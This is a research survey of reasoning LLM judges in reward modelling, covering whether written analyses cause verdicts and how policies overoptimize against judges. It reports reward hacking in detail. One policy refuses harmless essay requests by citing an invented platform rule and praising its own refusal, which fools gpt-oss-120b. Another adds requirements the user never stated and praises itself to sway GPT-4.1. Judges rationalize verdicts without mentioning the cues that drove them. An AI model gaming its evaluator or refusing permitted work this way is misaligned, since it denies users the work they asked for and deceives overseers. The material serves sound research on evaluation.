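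Lai and colleagues had people check 53 of the grading decisions and reported that they agreed closely with Gemini 3 Pro, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1 (F1 combines false alarms and misses). All 53 were HelpSteer3 pairs on which Qwen3-14B had chosen correctly. The check therefore supports the grading where references come from human comments, but it doesn't cover the references that Gemini wrote from labels alone. The gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is more convincing because it is also large, at 19 points, on HelpSteer3.

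Human comments are a better standard for judging critiques than a model's guess about why a label is right. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 critiques that they had marked as sound or flawed. When they asked a language model whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 36, GPT-5-mini on 24 and GPT-4o-mini on 13. When the models compared each critique's main points with those in the human annotators' comments, agreement rose to 45, 42 and 36. Without the human comments, the models evidently had trouble telling a sound critique from a plausible one. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests models on reasoning with deliberately broken or missing steps, likewise cautions that it is unclear whether model judges can tell when reasoning supports an answer.

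But people's comments aren't a perfect record of why they chose. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can readily explain a choice they never made. An annotator who quickly preferred a longer answer could write a sensible comment about its thoroughness. A judge that matches the comment would then be matching the annotator's justification.

There can also be more than one good reason to prefer one response in a pair. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the logic must be fairly objective because strong models from different companies mostly agree with the references. The models might also agree because they learned similar habits of explanation from similar text.

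### Testing whether the analysis causes the verdict

Even if a judge's reasons match the annotators' on every pair, it could still be choosing by length and then listing the flaws a careful reader would expect to see. To find out, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes.

One way to test whether the written reasons produce the verdict is to cut the analysis short. A researcher asks for a verdict before the judge writes anything, then after a quarter of the analysis, then after half, and compares each with the final verdict. Suppose the immediate verdict agrees with the final one on 90 of 100 pairs. The analysis can then account for at most 10 changed verdicts, and some of those may be ordinary variation between runs, which the researcher can check by asking for the immediate verdict again. If 8 of the changes correct a mistake and 2 introduce one, the analysis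 adds 6 points of accuracy. Agreement on the other 90 doesn't show that the reasons are false, because many pairs are easy, and a judge can base its immediate verdict on the same reasons it later writes down.

Comparisons of RM-R1 and of Zhang and colleagues' math verifier with versions that wrote no analysis suggest that writing one helps some judges on average, most clearly in math. But the versions being compared were trained separately, so the comparisons can't show which individual verdicts came from the analysis.

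Another way is to edit the analysis. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the judge found that one answer says "entanglement" where it should say "superposition". A researcher could swap the names of the two answers in that sentence and let the judge continue. If the verdict switches to the wrong answer, it depended on the written analysis. If it doesn't, either the sentence wasn't the cause or the judge detected the mistake. Yang and colleagues' bias detector provides indirect evidence that text can have this effect, since its written analyses helped GPT-4o much more than a bare yes or no did. But the detector is a separate model, and a judge may treat its own text differently.

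Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final choice from those activations before the text appears. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model had written its answer, in some cases before the first word of reasoning.

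They then pushed the activations toward the opposite decision. Depending on the model and test, this changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, and when it did, the written reasoning often rationalized the new decision instead of resisting it. The equivalent in a judge would be reasoning that argues for answer B after its activations were pushed toward B.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that models can keep writing out their reasoning without revealing that they are already strongly confident in an answer, though a probe can detect this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) mostly tested ordinary chat models, and its results were weaker in the one reasoning model it tested. Probes had some success at reading that model's final answer, but steering its activations rarely changed the answer. The paper suggests a practical reason for models to decide early. If a model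 is already confident, working everything out again wastes computation, and if it makes a mistake halfway through, returning to its first belief may be better than following the mistake.

These three experiments show that a model can write a convincing deliberation about a choice it has already made. However, none of them used a judge, and deciding whether to search the web is quite different from comparing two essays.

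Tests on judges have mostly used planted cues. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant information to the prompt, such as a claim about when an answer was written or how educated its author was. It measured how often verdicts changed when the cues were swapped and how often the judge's justification mentioned the cue. Some cues affected every judge's verdicts, but the justifications rarely mentioned them, even when the verdicts changed sharply. *The Silent Judge* uses a similar design, with labels attributing answers to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

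The same gap appears when reasoning models answer questions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarizes 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, a different group from the RM-R1 team. The 2025 work found that state-of-the-art reasoning models seldom revealed that they had used a hint, even when it had clearly influenced their answer.

However, written reasoning that doesn't mention a cue may still have affected the verdict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and supports this with other tests. One test replaces the reasoning with filler text, and if the answer changes, the original text had affected it. Detecting whether a model mentions a hint is also error-prone. The 20-billion-parameter model the paper used for this agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of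 the mentions it reported were real. For GPT-4o, 80% of the reported mentions were real.

Tapwal and colleagues look for a different sign of rationalization, in which the verdict stays the same while the reasons change. Their judges compare two summaries of a document, one from an older system that extracts sentences and one from a language model. The summaries stay the same, but the judges see them with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. In one version, the swapped labels come first and the correct ones later.

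If a judge prefers the same summary after the labels are swapped, but praises it as "fluent" the first time and "faithful to the source" the second, at least one of those reasons is probably a response to the label. Tapwal and colleagues measure how much the explanations change when the verdict doesn't, and whether their wording moves toward what the label suggests. They report substantial rationalization of this kind. Like the bias tests, this measure needs a baseline in which nothing has changed. It also can't detect a judge that always prefers longer summaries and gives the same false reasons whatever the labels.

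They also tested a way to make the verdict depend on the analysis. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing passages from the source. It can't change the notes afterward and has to score the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the winner. They report that this made the judges much less sensitive to the labels than the other prompts did. The notes affect the verdict by design, but a bias can still affect which passages the judge cites.

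A developer who can't see a judge's internals can test a stated reason by editing the answer. If the stated reason for picking the reply about the failed presentation is its bullet points, the developer can rewrite the advice as a paragraph and run the judge again. If the judge still picks that reply, the bullet points weren't necessary for the verdict, and the developer can test the sympathy next by removing it.

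## What happens when a model is trained to please a reasoning judge?

Label accuracy measures a judge on answers that already exist, but in training the policy writes new ones. If the judge overrates some unusual kind of answer, the policy will probably produce one by chance and then learn to produce more. A flaw that barely affects label accuracy can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

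Suppose a judge slightly overrates answers that end by claiming to have met every requirement, and the untrained policy writes such an ending once in 1,000 answers. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two of these answers, while a training run of a million answers would contain about 1,000. Suppose also that GRPO compares eight answers to a prompt, and the one with the ending scores 7.1 while the other seven score 7.0. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so that answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had scored 9. In practice the other seven scores would vary and hide much of the effect, but the bias always favors the same ending, so the effect adds up over many groups.

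Pan and colleagues point out that as training proceeds, the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### A model in place of the human raters

Detecting this problem requires a second evaluator that plays no part in training. Researchers need ratings of many answers at many points in a run, which is a lot to ask of people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold-standard judge, as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the small models, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of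 n answers, and tracked the scores from both the small models and the gold-standard judge.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold-standard score rose at first, then peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues found formulas that fit the curves well. They measure how far the policy has moved with d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

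gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly it starts to do harm. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and fall back to zero when d is 5. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found it still worked at n = 60,000.

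Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold-standard score that the policy could reach. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. If a reward model's scores were the true quality plus random noise of equal variance, half of any gain would be real, so the true score would rise more slowly than expected but never fall. The researchers therefore attribute the observed fall in the true score mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

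They also described a case in which a policy actively manipulates the reward model. They did not expect to see this because their models were too weak, but they warned that their formulas might stop working once models were capable of it.

A recent follow-up asks how much more labeling would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained scalar models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

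√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If this also holds for human labels, collecting more quick ratings is a slow way to make a reward model safer to optimize against.

### The Meta and Yale experiment

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) applied this design to reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict these scores.

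Some judges learned to output the score immediately. The others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

If the gold score is 8, a prediction of 6 earns 0.95 and a prediction of 2 earns 0.56. An output without a valid score earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to follow the required format, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

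The researchers then trained three chat models as policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 new prompts. The reward was the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each one. If the judge gave a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward was 7.4. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

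Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved for a while and then got much worse, whatever the size of the judge used in training. Larger training judges delayed the decline and led to higher peak scores. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original policy didn't prevent the decline.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising along with the training score. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge eventually declined, though less severely than those trained with the 1.7B judge without reasoning.

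These curves suggest that a small judge that reasons is harder to exploit than a larger one that doesn't. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Given a harmless request for an essay, it refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade the task. It then added text suggesting that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal, and made up a detailed rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It did this consistently in the 100 or so answers they inspected.

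In the published example, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal was correct, and gave it a 9. Its reasoning follows from that rule, but the rule came from the answer it was judging. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake when a fake expert led it to abandon a correct first judgment. The researchers planted the false claim in that test, whereas here the policy wrote it. A policy can write text in its answer that the judge treats like instructions, even though it can't edit the judge's instructions.

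Liu and colleagues expected some manipulation because it had appeared in earlier trial runs, and the judge's prompt already had rules against it. They tried several more versions of the prompt, some aimed specifically at this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. On its creative-writing section, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the section with hard prompts, it scored 39.1%, far behind o3's 86.8%. The two Qwen policies did worse on this benchmark than the Llama policy, so not every policy learned something that transferred.

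The researchers also trained a Llama policy with a judge that compares two answers. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, nearly the same as o3 on both. In its answers, it added requirements that the user never stated, showed that it met them, and repeatedly praised its own work. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and to mark down the other answer for missing them. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains a generative judge for creative writing, argues that comparing answers reduces reward hacking, such as exploiting the preference for length common in scalar models. Comparing answers may help with length, but it didn't protect this judge or GPT-4.1 from the policy's added requirements and self-praise.

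### Which judges the policies exploited

The table compares the judges in the Meta and Yale study. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. It measures how closely a judge's scores match gpt-oss-120b's, from about 0 for chance agreement to 100 for perfect agreement. The last column describes the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
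| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitating reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, imitating reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
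| 4B, imitating the longest reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitating the longest reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard did not predict what happened in training. The 14B judge without reasoning had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge, but the policies still exploited it. Adding rubrics, which are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, raised the 14B judge's agreement to the highest in the table but did not stop the exploitation. Two of the 8B reasoning judges had identical agreement (86.0), but only the one that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to clearly better policies.

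Longer reasoning went with higher gold-standard scores. But Liu and colleagues lengthened a judge's reasoning by having it imitate gpt-oss-120b at a higher effort setting, and the gold standard was also gpt-oss-120b, at high effort by default. The judge that reasoned longest was therefore also the closest copy of the evaluator, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of longer reasoning from the benefit of reasoning like the evaluator.

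The researchers conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential and that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising its verdicts. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too. When a policy finds an answer that this judge overrates, gpt-oss-120b overrates it as well, and the gold-standard score rises. A judge trained only on scores has weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so exploiting them lowers the gold-standard score. If so, the policies may have hacked both kinds of judge, but the experiment could detect it only in the judges trained only on scores.

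The Llama policy's refusals support this explanation for that policy, but the study doesn't show how much of each policy's gain came from such tricks. Some of the slow improvement in the first 700 steps may have been genuine. Lai and colleagues found that judges trained on good reasons produced policies that did better on outside tests, which suggests that better reasoning can lead to real gains.

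### Weaker and stronger judges in other experiments

Other experiments found a similar gap with judges that check an answer against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger models as the reference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgments, and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The stronger judge reduced reward hacking, but the panel still rejected a sizable share of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly marked as satisfied during training.

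*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that scores from a stronger judge of a different model family followed the familiar pattern of rising, peaking and then falling, while the training judge's score kept improving. It argues that simple bias can't explain this, since a judge that was merely generous would shift the whole curve by a constant without making it fall. It proposes randomly dropping some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that an answer written to fit one fixed list gets a lower reward.

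Similar tricks appear in other studies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the known exploits of such judges. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained on a score based on surface features learned to avoid committing to an answer while writing at greater length, with more citations and jargon. Because the score didn't penalize abstaining, a noncommittal answer was the safest way to earn it. The Llama policy's refusals similarly earned reward without risking a wrong answer.

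### Turning written verdicts into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, but a pairwise judge gives only a letter for the answer it prefers. Developers often have the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer, then use the probability it assigns to the new answer's letter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this works badly for judges that reason first. The analysis has usually settled the verdict before the judge gives its letter, so the probability is close to 0 or 1.

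Suppose a judge compares eight sampled answers of differing quality with a reference, and seven beat it. Those seven each get a reward of about 1, and the eighth gets about 0. GRPO then gives each of the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65, so the policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the others is best. If the judge instead compares the eight answers with one another and each earns a point per win, the rewards run from 0 to 7. The best answer then gets an advantage of +1.53, the second +1.09, and the worst −1.53.

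Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) uses such rankings. In one version, the judge compares the sampled answers with one another. In the other, it compares each answer with a few anchors, which are answers to the same prompt from a fixed reference model, and the answer gets a point for each anchor it beats. The judge can vote several times on each comparison. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, RRC drops the preference with the weakest support to make the order consistent.

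Wang and colleagues trained 8B judges on HelpSteer3 and then used them to train a Llama policy. The table shows the results for policies that reason before answering.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Reasoning judge, letter probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
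| Reasoning judge, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

With letter probabilities, the reasoning judge was worse than the scalar model on three of the five tests. Ranking against anchors put it ahead on all five. So accurate judges may have produced disappointing policies partly because developers discarded much of the information the judges could provide. Voting added another 0.2 to 1.9 points, in line with its small gains on most test sets.

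Language models grade the first three tests, so those scores are vulnerable to the kind of manipulation Liu and colleagues found. The other two tests have known answers, so the gain of almost 10 points on MATH is harder to fake. The gains show that ranking helps a reasoning judge, but they don't show how much the reasoning contributes, because the comparison doesn't include a judge that ranks answers without writing an analysis.

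Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Their judges check medical and scientific answers against rubrics. Some write a critique before the verdict, some write one after, and some give only the verdict. The researchers trained each of two small policies with a 3B judge and, separately, with a 20B judge. gpt-oss-120b then graded the policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons.

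Judges that wrote a critique before the verdict led to better policies than verdict-only judges in 7 of the 16 comparisons and worse ones in 8. Judges that wrote the critique after the verdict gave the best result in 12. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong critique can mislead a weak judge, and that giving the verdict first avoids this. But a critique written afterward can't change the verdict, so the wording of the prompt or chance must explain why verdict-first judges also beat verdict-only judges in 12 comparisons. Either could also explain other differences of similar size. The 20B judge is also a reasoning model, so it may have thought privately before writing anything.

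They also found that more accurate judgments did not reliably produce better policies. Scores from 0 to 10 led to better policies than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the 20B judge, they did so in 7 of 8, even though its scores were less accurate than its verdicts. The researchers attribute this to finer scores producing fewer ties, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from.

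### What judging costs during training

The Meta and Yale researchers used four machines with eight A100 graphics processors each to train the policy, and another four to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or about 7,700 processor-hours, half of them for judging. Each run involved at least 1.2 million answers, so at 982 tokens per verdict, the 8B judge would have generated more than a billion tokens.

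A pairwise judge needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair in a group of eight answers, while a judge that scores each answer alone needs only eight verdicts. Liu and colleagues estimate that training with the pairwise judge takes about six times as long on the same hardware, which would turn a five-day run into a month. They therefore tried it on only one policy.

Ranking answers against anchors takes fewer comparisons than sorting them only when there are very few anchors, though Wang and colleagues present it as the more efficient method. By their formula, sorting 16 answers takes roughly 64 comparisons, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 128. With eight votes on each of those 128 comparisons, the judge would write 1,024 analyses for one prompt. Most of the gain came from the first 8 to 16 anchors, and with 256 anchors the results leveled off or got slightly worse.

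Having the judge pick from several of the policy's answers avoids the compute needed to train the policy further. Zhang and colleagues found that the average gain under gpt-oss-120b rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. Selection also changes behavior less than reinforcement learning does, because it can only choose answers that the original policy already writes. By Gao and colleagues' measure, picking the best of 40 moves the policy a distance d of only about 1.6, and a strategy as strange as inventing rules would rarely appear among the 40. However, every user request then needs 40 answers and the judge's verdicts on them.

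### When people check the policy

Few experiments have people read what the trained policy writes. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), model judges and human annotators compared a policy trained with reinforcement learning against its starting model, without knowing which was which. The majority vote of the four model judges favored the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting model in 13.3%. The majority of the annotators favored the trained policy in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

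Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 83% of the time in the models' judgments and 85% in the human annotators' judgments, so there is no sign that this policy had learned to fool the models. But the test was small and the annotators were not experts, so it probably wouldn't reveal subtle flaws.

Two studies of story writing used more demanding readers. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had professional screenwriters label 500 pairs of stories and explain their choices, to test a generative judge. People then compared the trained policy's stories with those of other models and rated them for coherence, creativity and engagement. Both tests are useful because a judge can agree with the screenwriters and still produce a bad policy. For *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories from a trained policy and a 4B baseline. Any two of them agreed on 77%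 to 85% of the pairs. They showed no significant preference for longer or shorter stories, so the trained policy could not have won comparisons through length alone.

That level of agreement limits how precisely people can measure small gains in writing, but they would easily notice if a policy refused to write the story.

### What a gold-standard model can and can't show

A gold-standard judge, a stronger evaluator independent of the training judge, is most informative when its score falls. If the training judge's score rises at the same time, the policy has almost certainly exploited the training judge. A rising gold-standard score is much weaker evidence of improvement, because the policy may have found a flaw that both judges share.

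How likely two models are to share a flaw depends on how they are related. In Gao and colleagues' study, the small models learned only the gold standard's choices, while the successful judges in the Meta and Yale study also learned its reasoning. GPT-4.1, the benchmark judge that the policy also fooled, comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so it was not a fully independent check. Zhang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to grade policies trained with a smaller model from the same family. A panel of models from several companies would share fewer flaws, but would probably still share some because the models learn from similar text.

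Gao and colleagues noted another limit of the method, which is that treating a model's scores as the truth leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want. In ordinary training, that gap includes hurried raters' mistakes. An experiment with a gold-standard model can therefore test whether a reasoning judge is harder to exploit than a scalar one, but it can't test whether either judge avoids those mistakes.

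Researchers can check the gold standard itself against people. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 answers without knowing which model or stage of training each came from. The model evaluator's agreement with them was 0.786 on the same scale (out of 1), while their agreement with one another was 0.807. Including answers from different stages of training matters because the invented rules appeared only after long training, so a check of only the starting policy's answers would have found nothing wrong with gpt-oss-120b.

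Liu and colleagues suggest retraining the judge to reject exploits once developers find them, changing its prompt or rubrics during training, and using several judges at once. Gao and colleagues estimated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times during a run adds β × d × log k to the final gold-standard score. But the policy adapts to each repair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a cycle that is most visible when the evaluator is weaker than the policy.

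Retraining also works only if the source of the new labels isn't fooled. If gpt-oss-120b had labeled the refusals, the next judge would have learned to reward them again. A person would be much harder to fool here, because someone who asked for an essay and got a refusal citing a nonexistent rule would probably rate it badly within seconds. The quick human ratings that reasoning judges are supposed to improve on would probably have caught an error that gpt-oss-120b missed after reasoning at length.
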